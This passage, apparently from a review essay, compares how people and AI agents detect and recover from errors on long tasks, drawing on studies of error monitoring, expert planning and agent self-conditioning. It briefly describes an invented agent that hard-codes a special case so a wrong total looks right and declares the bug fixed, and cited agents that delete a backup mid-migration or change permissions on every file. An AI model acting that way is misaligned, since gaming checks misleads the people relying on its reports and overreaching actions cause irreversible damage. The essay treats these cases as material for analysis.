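In the oldest account, the brain compares the response it made with the one it intended, and the signal reflects a mismatch. LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* that this is puzzling, because a brain that already had the right response should have used it. Rabbitt's committee offers a solution, since the right response may become clear only after the action has begun.

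A machine that worked this way would have to record what it did and then work out again what it should have done, using more evidence or a different route. If the second attempt starts from the same false assumption, the two answers will agree and the machine will detect no error. People seem to have the same limitation. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Dehaene, Posner and Tucker in which the early negativity followed slips but not mistakes, where people correctly carried out the wrong rule.

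Yeung and colleagues propose that the brain only has to register conflict between responses to detect an error. Suppose someone presses the key for S when the answer is H. At that moment, the activations might be 0.8 for S and 0.1 for H. As the brain continues to process the letter, H rises to 0.6 while S falls to 0.5. If conflict is the product of the two activations, it rises from 0.08 to 0.30. After a correct response, further processing supports the choice already made, so conflict stays low.

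In the model's simulations of the flanker task, conflict after the response was enough to detect errors reliably. The model also implies that any conflict on correct trials should come before the response, and brain recordings from an experiment were consistent with this.

To detect its own errors this way, a machine would need a graded measure of how strongly it favours each possible action, and it would have to keep updating that measure after acting. It would not need a separate store of right answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, but close probabilities before a choice mostly indicate that the choice is hard. In Yeung and colleagues' model, errors stand out because of conflict between possible actions after the person has acted.

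The third account, which Holroyd and Coles proposed in 2002, holds that the signal occurs when things are going worse than predicted. The brain forecasts how well the task will turn out. When the forecast drops, dopamine-releasing neurons become less active, which produces the signal and helps the person learn. Simulations by Holroyd and colleagues (2005) indicate that such a monitor could use internal information about the response.

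This account fits the findings that feedback bringing bad news also produces a negative voltage, about 250 milliseconds later, and that people's response to their own errors grows as they learn a task. However, LoTemplio and colleagues describe the evidence for a link with dopamine as mixed. Later work also suggests that the response to feedback mainly reflects good news, which would weaken the parallel with the response to errors.

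A machine that detected its own errors from within would need to predict whether it will succeed and update that prediction after every step. To train it to do this, developers would need many attempts with known outcomes, which are slow to collect when each attempt takes hours.

Dumsky and colleagues argue that all three accounts depend on some representation of the correct response. Even in the conflict account, H must become active before it can compete with S. Someone who believes that every amount is in cents has no competing response to activate.

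### What people do after an error

If monitoring leads to control, people should behave differently after noticing an error, and they usually do slow down. Rabbitt found this in 1966, but only for the first correct response after a correction. Many researchers interpreted the slowing as deliberate caution.

The slowing does not reliably make people more accurate. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (Kirschner, Humann and colleagues, 2020), 63 people judged whether each of 1,000 numbers was above or below 55. They had to press a different key if the number was 49 or 62, or if it repeated the previous one. After each response, they said whether they thought it was right.

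Participants made errors on about 13% of trials and noticed 58% of those errors. They slowed down by 11.5 milliseconds on the trial after a noticed error but didn't slow down after an unnoticed one. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points after noticed errors and 5 after unnoticed ones, but neither increase was statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other factors.

After people noticed an error, the size of the digits on the screen affected their speed more, even though size was irrelevant to the task. If the error had made them more careful, they should have ignored the size more successfully. The result fits a different explanation, in which an error is a rare and surprising event that briefly pulls attention away from the task. If surprise is the cause, an unexpected success should slow people too.

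In *Improving the study of error monitoring with consideration of behavioral performance measures*, Schroder and Moser (2014) report that when people slow down after an error, the slowing is typically unrelated to their accuracy afterward or goes with lower accuracy. They recommend measuring accuracy directly. LoTemplio and colleagues add that none of the common ways of calculating the slowing gives consistent results for the same person, so some of the conflicting findings may be noise.

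Timing could explain some of the rest. LoTemplio and colleagues describe a theory by Wessel that an error first disrupts whatever comes next, and useful adjustments take longer. People would then do worse if the next trial came immediately and better if they had time to recover. If so, these fast tasks understate what people gain from noticing an error in work like programming, where they can usually stop for a minute.

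The early brain response is also a weak predictor of what people do next. LoTemplio and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people with larger responses slowed down slightly more on average (a correlation of 0.20). The correlation was stronger, at 0.52, from trial to trial within the same person. Few studies have looked at accuracy on the next trial, and several of those found no reliable link with the size of the early response.

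### Measuring judgment separately from skill

In *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, Steinhauser and Yeung (2012) treat noticing an error as a separate decision, in which evidence of the error builds up until it reaches a threshold. Some people might be better at noticing their errors than others who do the original task equally well.

The percentage of errors someone notices is a poor measure of the ability to detect one's own errors, because a person who doubts everything will notice every error but also mistake many correct answers for errors. Comparing a person's confidence in their right and wrong answers is better, but the difference in confidence tends to be larger for skilled people simply because they have better evidence.

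Maniscalco and Lau (2012) introduced meta-d′, a measure of how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy. It builds on d′, which measures how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart and is 0 for someone who is guessing. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce a person's pattern of confidence if they made full use of their evidence. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how much of the available evidence goes into their confidence.

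Suppose three workers decide whether each of 1,000 orders is in dollars or yen. Both currencies are equally common, and no worker favours either.

| Worker | Correct | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | d′ | meta-d′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 59% | 14% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 84% | 59% | 36% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 69% | 59% | 36% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ana and Ben are equally skilled, but Ben is often sure of his wrong answers. Cleo's confidence follows the same pattern as Ben's, but Cleo has less information and uses all of it.

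Ana and Ben each get about 159 orders wrong. If they recheck every answer they aren't confident about and fix the errors they find, Ana has 23 errors left and Ben has 57. Ana rechecks 477 orders and Ben 443, so most of her advantage comes from being better at telling which of her answers might be wrong. If errors like these could ruin a task, she could manage tasks about 2.5 times as long as Ben could.

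The ratio can also exceed 1 if someone gains evidence after answering, as Rabbitt's participants did. A fair comparison of people and agents would use a measure like this, since the two differ in skill as well as in judgment. But the measure requires many similar decisions with known right answers, and an eight-hour project has few of those.

### Errors made with high confidence

People are least likely to recheck the errors they are confident about, but they correct these errors best once someone points them out. In *Errors committed with high confidence are hypercorrected* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2001), people answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer and then saw the right answer. On a second test, they were more likely to correct the errors they had been sure about than the ones they had doubted.

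Errors that people make confidently can be easier to correct than those they make tentatively, which is surprising because strongly held beliefs might be expected to resist correction. One explanation is that people are startled to be wrong about something that seemed certain, so they pay more attention to the right answer. Surprise may therefore help someone who has time to study what went wrong, though it may disrupt the next key press in a rapid task.

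Another explanation, compatible with the first, is that people are often confident about subjects they know well, so some of the advantage comes from knowledge they already had. Metcalfe and Finn (2011) found that people who had been confident in a wrong answer were more likely to guess correctly on a second try, before seeing the correct answer.

The correction can also wear off. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) tested people again after a week and found that they were still better at correcting errors they had made confidently than errors they had been less sure of. But when people failed to correct an error, they were more likely to repeat the original wrong answer if they had been confident in it.

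These experiments are closer to long projects than the flanker task is, because a false belief is a mistake rather than a slip. They suggest that a programmer who was certain about the cents would respond strongly to wrong totals in yen. But they tested how people correct mistakes after an experimenter tells them they are wrong, so they don't show that people can detect a confident mistake from within.

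### From one second to several hours

Most of the evidence for internal detection comes from tasks where people know the rules and make each decision in about a second. The early brain response also occurs outside the flanker task. A thesis, *The Error-Related Negativity*, found it when people judged sentences and searched their memory. LoTemplio and colleagues list a study of copy-typing in which the size of the response was linked to how quickly and accurately people typed next, though the brain data came from only 11 people. Typing is a continuous task that people do in real work, but someone copying a text still has the right answer in front of them.

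The findings apply best to slips, such as typing 10 instead of 100. A programmer may well correct a slip like this before the end of the line, perhaps without noticing. Over several hours, many such repairs could prevent a lot of trouble. But they probably can't explain why human success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, because repairing a fixed share of errors doesn't flatten the curve. People would flatten it by getting better at catching errors during a task or by going back to fix old ones, but experiments on single key presses don't test either.

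For mistakes, the evidence is weaker, and some of it counts against this view. The early response seems to be missing when people correctly follow the wrong rule. In Kirschner and colleagues' experiment, people failed to notice 42% of their errors even though they had only a few rules to keep in mind. People also overlook mistakes in real work. The students who were sure they had learned everything had minutes to think about it but still misjudged half of the items.

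The best evidence that people can detect their own mistakes from within is Dumsky and colleagues' finding that people can recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. This ability doesn't depend on a fast automatic comparison, so it could plausibly work over hours. But people need to know what a wrong answer looks like, and the experimenters had told their participants this. A programmer who has handled foreign payments might doubt the rule about cents long before reaching the file with yen in it, but one who has only seen dollars would have no reason to.

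## The view that experts plan in ways that expose and contain errors

A programmer with no reason to doubt the rule about cents can still allow for being wrong about something. They could run every example file in the first ten minutes, before writing any code for discounts and taxes. They would then discover the yen while only one line of the script depended on the mistake. On this view, experts recover well because of how they organise their work, even if they are no better than other people at sensing errors.

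A plan can help at every stage of recovery. If each subgoal has an expected result, the programmer can compare it with the actual result. If they test risky assumptions early, there is less code to search when a test fails. Saving a copy of the script before each change makes a bad repair easy to undo. A rule for when to abandon an approach limits the loss when they can't work out what is wrong.

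Limiting the work lost to each error matters more as tasks get longer. The table applies the earlier formula with rework to two workers who each get 1% of steps wrong and repair 90% of those errors. One tests everything early and redoes 10 steps for each repair. The other finds errors late, and each repair means redoing half as many steps as the task contains.

| Task length | Success with early tests | Success with late discovery |
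|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 90% | 84% |
| 200 steps | 80% | 46% |
| 400 steps | 64% | 4% |

With early tests, the hazard is constant. With late discovery, success falls much faster as tasks get longer, because doubling the length of the task also doubles the work each repair takes. If people tested early and agents found their errors late, human success would fall more slowly even if both repaired the same share of errors. But the human curve in METR's data seems to be flatter than a constant hazard would produce. Early tests can't make it that flat, so they would explain only part of the pattern.

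### Abandoning an approach

Some of the best-known evidence on planning comes from mathematics. Schoenfeld (2023) describes research from the 1980s in which he filmed students working on unfamiliar problems. He then charted, minute by minute, whether they were reading, analysing, exploring, planning, carrying out a plan or checking.

*Learning to Think Mathematically* describes a problem in which two students had to find the three points on a circle that form the triangle with the largest area. They guessed that the triangle should be equilateral and started to compute its area. After 20 minutes they were still computing and couldn't say how knowing the area would help. In about 60% of the attempts in Schoenfeld's collection of more than 100 recordings, students stuck to a quick first choice in this way.

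A mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem spent more than half his time making sense of it. He kept commenting on how the solution was going and dropped ideas that led nowhere. He had plenty of bad ideas, and at the start he could recall fewer of the relevant facts than most of the students. This suggests that his advantage came from managing the search well. The record covers only one person, but Schoenfeld considers it typical of experts.

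Changing course can help more than people expect. Suppose each approach to a problem with a 20-minute limit has a 30% chance of being right, and a right approach takes 8 minutes to finish. A person who always sticks with the first approach succeeds 30% of the time. Dropping each wrong approach after 8 minutes leaves time for two attempts and raises the success rate to 51%. Dropping wrong approaches after 4 minutes allows four attempts and raises it to 76%, provided the person never drops a right approach by mistake.

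Students can learn to notice when an approach isn't working and change it. In Schoenfeld's course, they spent about a third of class time solving problems in small groups while he walked around asking what they were doing, why, and how it would help. After the course, students stuck with their first approach regardless of how it was going in fewer than 20% of attempts, and they solved more problems. One pair dropped an approach within a few minutes because it relied on an unfounded assumption. They spent eight and a half minutes on complicated computations for a second approach, decided it was getting them nowhere, and soon solved the problem with a third.

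The course also taught problem-solving strategies, so the questions may not account for all the extra solutions. But the pair's behaviour shows how someone can recover from a mistake they missed at the time, just by noticing that they aren't making progress.

### Expecting a particular result

An expert may also know more about what should happen if a plan is working. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them.

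The undergraduates tended to group problems with similar objects, such as blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped them by physical principle, such as conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. Both groups made between eight and nine categories on average, but the PhD students took 45 seconds per problem and the undergraduates took 30.

In another of their experiments, two experts and two novices each had three minutes to say everything they knew about a type of problem. For inclined planes, the experts named solution methods and the conditions under which each works. The novices mostly listed features such as the angle of the plane and the mass of the block.

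An expert who knows the conditions for using a method can check whether a problem meets them. In one study, two physicists read problems aloud and explained how they would approach them. One had a method in mind after reading, on average, a fifth of each problem, and used the rest to test her choice. For a block that falls onto a spring, she thought of conservation of energy almost immediately, then looked for a clear start and end point and for any force that would remove energy. A novice given the same problem wrote one equation for gravity and another for the spring, and set them equal because both contained a force.

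These experiments measured how people classify problems, not how they recover from errors, and some involved only four people. The difference between experts and novices may also depend on which novices were chosen. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave a similar sorting task to three introductory classes, and their results contrast with those of Chi and colleagues.

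Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents they had handled. The interviews covered 156 points at which an officer could have chosen differently. The officers had compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, they had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what usually works.

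Commanders who recognised a type of fire also knew what to expect next. At a plastics factory, one commander aimed the hoses at the source of the smoke. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was hitting the seat of the fire. It didn't, so he concluded the fire was burning further inside.

In another case, an officer led a crew into a house and sprayed what looked like the seat of the fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed from a fire in the basement. He attributed the decision to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he was responding to a mismatch between what he expected and what he found.

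This officer detected a mistake without knowing the right answer, as some people did in the laboratory experiment by Dumsky and colleagues. But he relied on his experience of how heat, sound and water go together in a house fire, rather than on an experimenter telling him what a wrong answer would look like.

Only three of the 156 decisions in the interviews involved a mismatch that led to a new plan. The officers were also describing events from memory, and the researchers had no formal measure of whether different people would have coded the interviews the same way.

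### Testing a plan by imagining it

Officers sometimes tested a plan by imagining it. One of them arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign. He first considered a standard rescue harness, but it attaches from the front, and he realised that turning her over would endanger both her and the crew. He rejected a second type of harness for the same reason, then settled on a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders. Imagining each plan let him find two errors before they could do any harm, and the whole process took less than a minute.

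He missed a third. The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through it. She survived because another crew had raised a ladder underneath and caught her.

Looking further ahead seems to be part of getting better at a task. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, trying to get four in a row. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves to estimate how far ahead the person planned and how often they overlooked something on the board.

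Thirty people played five sessions each and improved by 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate skill. On the usual version of that scale, a player who gains 90 points should score about 63% on average against their former self. The researchers attributed 36 of the points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Both estimates have a standard error of more than 10 points, so the data don't show which mattered more. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, planning also became deeper and lapses rarer with experience.

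But in another experiment, people planned further ahead with 20 seconds per move than with 5, yet played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more, which cancelled out the benefit.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place these results in a long debate about whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The commanders seem to have used both, since they recognised a plan first and sometimes tested it afterwards. But board-game players know the rules and can see every piece, while someone planning a script may not know everything that affects it. If they assume all amounts are in dollars, they can imagine every step correctly and still never consider that some might be in yen.

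### Learning by making errors

If dealing with errors is a skill, practice should improve it. Error management training gives people difficult tasks with little guidance, so that they are bound to make errors, and tells them that errors are a good way to learn. Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 studies (2,183 participants) that compared this training with either step-by-step instruction or free exploration without encouragement to make errors.

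People who had the training did better by 0.44 standard deviations on average, which puts a typical trainee ahead of about 67% of the comparison group. The benefit was 0.20 standard deviations on tasks that resembled the training and 0.80 on tasks that required new solutions, where a typical trainee was ahead of about 79% of the comparison group. Trainees did not do significantly better during the training itself.

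Keith and Frese's earlier study, *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training*, linked the benefit to two habits. Trainees learned to control their frustration after an error, and they planned, monitored and evaluated their own work more. Schoenfeld tried to teach the second habit with his questions.

Nearly all the studies assigned people to groups at random, so the training very probably caused the improvement. It is less clear that better recovery was the reason, since the studies mostly measured performance on a later task. Compared with free exploration alone, the benefit was only 0.19 standard deviations, so much of the overall effect may come from exploring. Most participants were learning to use software or search databases, and none of the studies tested projects like the longest ones in METR's suite.

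People may also need to see their errors to learn from them. Error training clearly helped when the task gave clear feedback and had no significant benefit when it didn't, although the difference between the two kinds of task was not statistically significant. In one study of database searching, where it is hard to tell whether a search has found the right records, people given error training did about three quarters of a standard deviation worse than people given step-by-step instruction.

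### One bug, two records

Suppose an expert and an agent both have to fix the script for customer orders. An order of 1,200 yen with 10% tax should come to 1,320, but the script gives 13.20. Both wrongly blame the tax function at first. The records below are invented, but researchers have documented similar failures in agents.

| | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | If tax is the problem, the amount before tax will be right | None |
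| First action | Prints the amount before tax, which is 12.00 instead of 1,200 | Adds a special case that multiplies the total by 100 when the tax rate is 10% |
| Response | Drops the tax idea and looks at how the script reads amounts | Sees a total of 1,320 and concludes that the bug is fixed |
| Repair | Saves a copy, divides by 100 only for dollars, and makes the script stop at any currency it doesn't know | Keeps the special case |
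| Final check | Reruns every file and expects the dollar orders to stay the same | Reruns the last file, which passes |

The agent's script now charges 100 times too much for any dollar order with 10% tax. The expert was no better at guessing the cause, but started with a one-minute test that could prove the guess wrong and didn't change the script. The agent's first action made the total look right for the wrong reason, which removed the best evidence of the mistake.

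The expert also prepared for errors that nobody had found yet. If a later file contains Kuwaiti dinars, which have three decimal places, the script will stop instead of producing wrong totals.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of agents that failed to guard against errors. One agent was moving a database and deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data, which left no way to recover. Another had to change the permissions on certain files but changed them on every file without first checking which ones qualified.

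### Planning failures in agents

Wang and colleagues tested how such failures change as tasks get longer. They lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip, or by combining several tasks into one. They defined length as the fewest actions needed to complete the task, so repeated failures at an easy step did not add to it.

In more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, failures of planning and memory came to dominate as tasks got longer. The memory failures included forgetting a constraint the agent had been given earlier.

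A language model labelled the failures, and the researchers compared its labels with those of human experts on 40 runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the model and the experts was 0.84, and agreement among the experts was 0.61. The model's labels are therefore about as good as human ones, but human experts often disagree about why an agent failed.

One run can also have several labels. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent might plan badly because it has forgotten a constraint, in which case a better record of constraints would help more than practice at planning. Longer tasks also require more planning, so planning failures could become more common even if agents planned each part equally well. Wang and colleagues tested only agents, and human experts might also fail at planning more often on longer tasks.

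Other studies classify errors differently, so the share of failures attributed to planning depends partly on the classification used. Wang and colleagues count choosing a wrong action as a planning error. *TRAIL* (2025) counts choosing the wrong tool as a reasoning error and has a separate category for planning and coordination. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has no main category for planning. It divides failures into reasoning, control flow and action, and counts getting stuck in a loop or stopping too early as control-flow problems.

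*CUADebug* (2026) describes a better way to find the source of a failure. Annotators work backward from the end of a failed run to the earliest step that introduced a new error, ignoring steps that only inherited an earlier error. They must also specify what the agent should have done at that step. In the yen example, this method would lead annotators to the rule about cents, even though the run ended with a faulty special case in the tax function.

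### When a result contradicts the plan

Bad initial plans would matter less if agents revised them when the results were wrong, but some agents have trouble doing this. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) examined 204 runs by three agent systems with two models, and 104 of the runs failed. In one of the three common planning problems, the model learned nothing from an error and repeated the same failed subtask until it ran out of attempts.

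Kwa and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 and o1 suggests that endless repetition may be a weakness of older models. But a revised plan can still be poor. In an example from *Devil's Advocate* (2024), an agent had to write a refund request in the only text box on a page. After failing, it wrote a new plan that added a fuller explanation and the date of purchase but repeated the mistake of trying to type into several boxes that didn't exist.

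More recent agents can also settle on an answer too early. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) collected thousands of short explanations of errors by agents that search for and combine information. The errors included premature commitment and reliance on unverified evidence, which resemble the behaviour of Schoenfeld's students before the course.

Agents do revise their plans successfully in some settings. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes an experiment in which agents used tools to work with data. Agents that wrote a full plan and changed it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that planned again at every step, and they processed a third to a half as much text. The tasks were well defined, which probably made it easier to see that a plan had failed. The total of 1,320 in the yen example would not have prompted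 either kind of agent to plan again.

The survey also includes some evidence that planning itself holds agents back. Plan-and-Act, a system with one model trained to plan and another trained to carry out the plan, closed much of the gap on long web tasks. But breaking a task into more parts doesn't always help, because the instructions for a part may not match what the agent needs when it gets there.

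### Where experts fixate

Experts' plans can also hide errors. When the woman slipped out of the ladder belt, the crew could have held her with a rope tied around her wrists. The commander thought of this only afterwards, because firefighters no longer regarded ropes as a main rescue tool. In most of the 156 decisions, the officers considered only one option. Doing so saves time when the situation is typical, but an officer who has misread the situation has no alternative ready.

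Appearances can also mislead physicists. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people to judge whether two problems would have similar solutions. The experts relied mainly on the underlying principles, but their judgments were clearly worse when superficial similarities interfered.

Experience helps less when the work is unfamiliar. One fire that Klein and colleagues studied, at an oil pumping station, was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen and took almost a week to contain. At 12 of the 22 decision points, the officers had to compare options or invent new ones, and they eventually brought in consultants.

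METR's human baseliners were skilled but new to the tasks, which is a problem for the idea that expert planning explains METR's data. They could use general habits, such as testing assumptions early and dropping an approach that isn't working, but they would have had fewer of the specific expectations that warned the officer in the burning house. Schoenfeld's example of the mathematician suggests that the general habits help even on unfamiliar problems, but nobody has shown that METR's baseliners used them more than the agents did.

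Better planning also wouldn't help an agent that doesn't follow its plan. *AgentRx* (2026) has a separate category for agents that have the right goal and all the information they need but still skip required steps or add unnecessary ones. Models can make such errors even when someone else supplies a correct plan. For example, an agent whose instructions begin with "run every example file first" could still start with the tax function.

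## The view that agents are misled by the record of their own work

An agent can also fail even when it has a correct plan and all the information it needs. A language model writes each step by continuing the text in its context, and much of its training is predicting which text is likely to come next. If the context contains many errors, another error may be a likely continuation. People don't carry a word-for-word record of their mistakes from one decision to the next, so they could do better on long tasks even if they were no better than agents at planning or noticing errors.

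### A running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. They tested it with a task that requires no planning or prior knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57.

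The researchers first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and made them answer without reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, so the difficulty lay in keeping track of the total at the same time.

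Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong, and accuracy would have stayed the same if the error rate had been constant.

A longer context can make a model less accurate, whatever the context contains. To separate this effect from self-conditioning, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. After an entirely correct history, the models were still less accurate than on turn 1, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased.

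Larger model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but did worse as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model picks up a pattern of mistakes the same way it picks up a pattern from good examples in a prompt. If so, improving a model's use of context could make self-conditioning worse.

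### Reasoning before answering

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that developers train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers rather than likely text. Another is that the researchers removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models started each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

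Gemma3 models still showed self-conditioning when prompted to write out their steps. This doesn't settle which reason is right, because those steps also had to stay in the context.

Most leading models now reason before they answer, but *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this solves self-conditioning. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues showed 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. The table gives accuracy on 13 hard problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

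| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% |

The drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are small enough to be chance, and GPT-5 did slightly better on another competition when given a wrong solution. The effect is large for the weaker models, and telling them that the solution was wrong did not remove it. On a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new answers were closer in structure to the wrong solution than the answers they wrote from scratch were.

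Qwen3 models had opposite results in the two studies, probably because a list of old totals is easier to ignore than a full but faulty argument about the current problem. An agent fixing a bug faces the harder case, because its failed attempts concern the same bug. However, the wrong solutions came from a few strong open models, so most of the 11 models were given another model's errors rather than their own.

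### Tests on newer models

Users sometimes find that a model keeps suggesting the same failed fix, then solves the bug at once in a new session. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues studied this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mistakes in the context, either from the model's earlier reply or a user's suggestion, reduced performance by 38% on mathematical problems and 40% on coding. With small open models, performance fell by at least a further 14% when the mistake appeared five times instead of once. The models also tended to repeat correct solutions from the context when others would have worked, so part of the effect is a general bias toward repeating what came before.

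*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.4, on questions about videos over several turns. After giving a wrong answer once, a model changed it on the next turn 61.5% of the time. That rate fell to 44.4% after two turns in a row with the same wrong answer, 32.9% after three, and 23.5% after four or more.

The model may change fewer of its wrong answers over time because the remaining ones are to harder questions, rather than because it has become attached to them. Suppose a model changes a wrong answer 80% of the time on easy questions and 20% of the time on hard ones, however often it has already given that answer. If 69% of the first wrong answers are to easy questions, the share of remaining wrong answers it changes after one, two, three and four turns is 61%, 41%, 27% and 22%. This is close to the observed decline, even though the example assumes no attachment.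 The study was right to use edited histories to separate the two explanations, and the raw percentages should not count as evidence of self-conditioning.

None of these studies repeats Sinha and colleagues' experiment on a reasoning model from late 2026. Together they make it likely that wrong answers in the context still affect recent models but affect the best ones less.

### Why repaired errors could still matter

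Self-conditioning can't cause a model's first error, because the context contains no earlier errors. It can affect the success rate only when an agent can still complete the task after its first error, so it is closely tied to recovery.

Repairing an error in the script doesn't remove it from the context. The faulty line, the error message and the discussion of both are still there unless the harness deletes them. Suppose an agent starts with an error rate of 1% per step and repairs 90% of its errors, but each repaired error adds another percentage point to the rate. With p as the initial error rate and r as the share repaired, the chance of getting through n steps is roughly

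1 / (r + (1 − r) · e^(pn))

| Task length | Repaired errors have no further effect | Each repaired error adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 90% | 85% |
| 200 steps | 82% | 61% |
| 400 steps | 67% | 16% |

Both workers in the table repair the same share of errors, but the chance of failing at each step rises for the one whose errors stay in the record. This cuts the task length at which success is 50% from 693 steps to about 240. If agents were like this worker and people were not, human success would fall more slowly as tasks got longer. But the size of the rise is invented, and experiments on agents suggest that much of the harm from a long record has other causes.

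### Longer tasks without earlier errors

Zhao's controlled experiments isolate one of these causes. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B a starting number and two lists, and the model reasoned before it answered. At each step it had to multiply the current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. For example, starting from 2, entries of 3 and 1 give 7. The model attempted each of 100 such problems eight times at each length.

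The model got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps began a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573 runs. A run dropped out of the count at its first wrong value, so earlier wrong answers can't explain the difference. The model might have made errors in its reasoning and corrected them before answering, but the simplest explanation is that the longer task was harder from the start.

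To find out why, Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values. In this experiment, doubling the task lowered performance by 9.5 percentage points overall. The longer lists alone lowered it by 11.5 points and asking for more steps lowered it by about 1, while an extra sentence about which values to give seemed to raise it by about 3. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the prompt. On a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 reduced performance by 31.5 points, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that.

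Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The error rate returned to the level of a 24-step task. The restart halved the lists and removed all the earlier reasoning, right or wrong, so the improvement may not have come from forgetting past errors. The restart also required someone to know the correct value at the midpoint.

Length still matters for much stronger models. In *Grid-Bench* (2026), models had to work out the complete state of a simulated world after a series of events. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. It answered about each series separately, so its earlier answers could not have misled it. But more events also require more work, so the drop is not purely an effect of longer text.

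A wrong result can also spread without making any new error more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a series of records and number each one. Without interference, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in its history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, adding 1 correctly each time. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, all of those later steps would count as correct.

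In the yen example, totals that use the wrongly divided amounts are inherited errors, and correcting one line fixes them all. Under self-conditioning, several failed repairs would make the agent more likely to break the discount function as well. Under a length effect, the agent would overlook the currency field among hundreds of lines, even if all of them were correct. People inherit errors too, so only self-conditioning and length could explain an advantage of the kind proposed here.

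### Signs of self-conditioning in working agents

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had annotated, counting those in which the annotations said the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require web searches and other tools), 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop). These figures probably overstate the effect, because an agent that never knew how to do the task would also repeat its mistakes.

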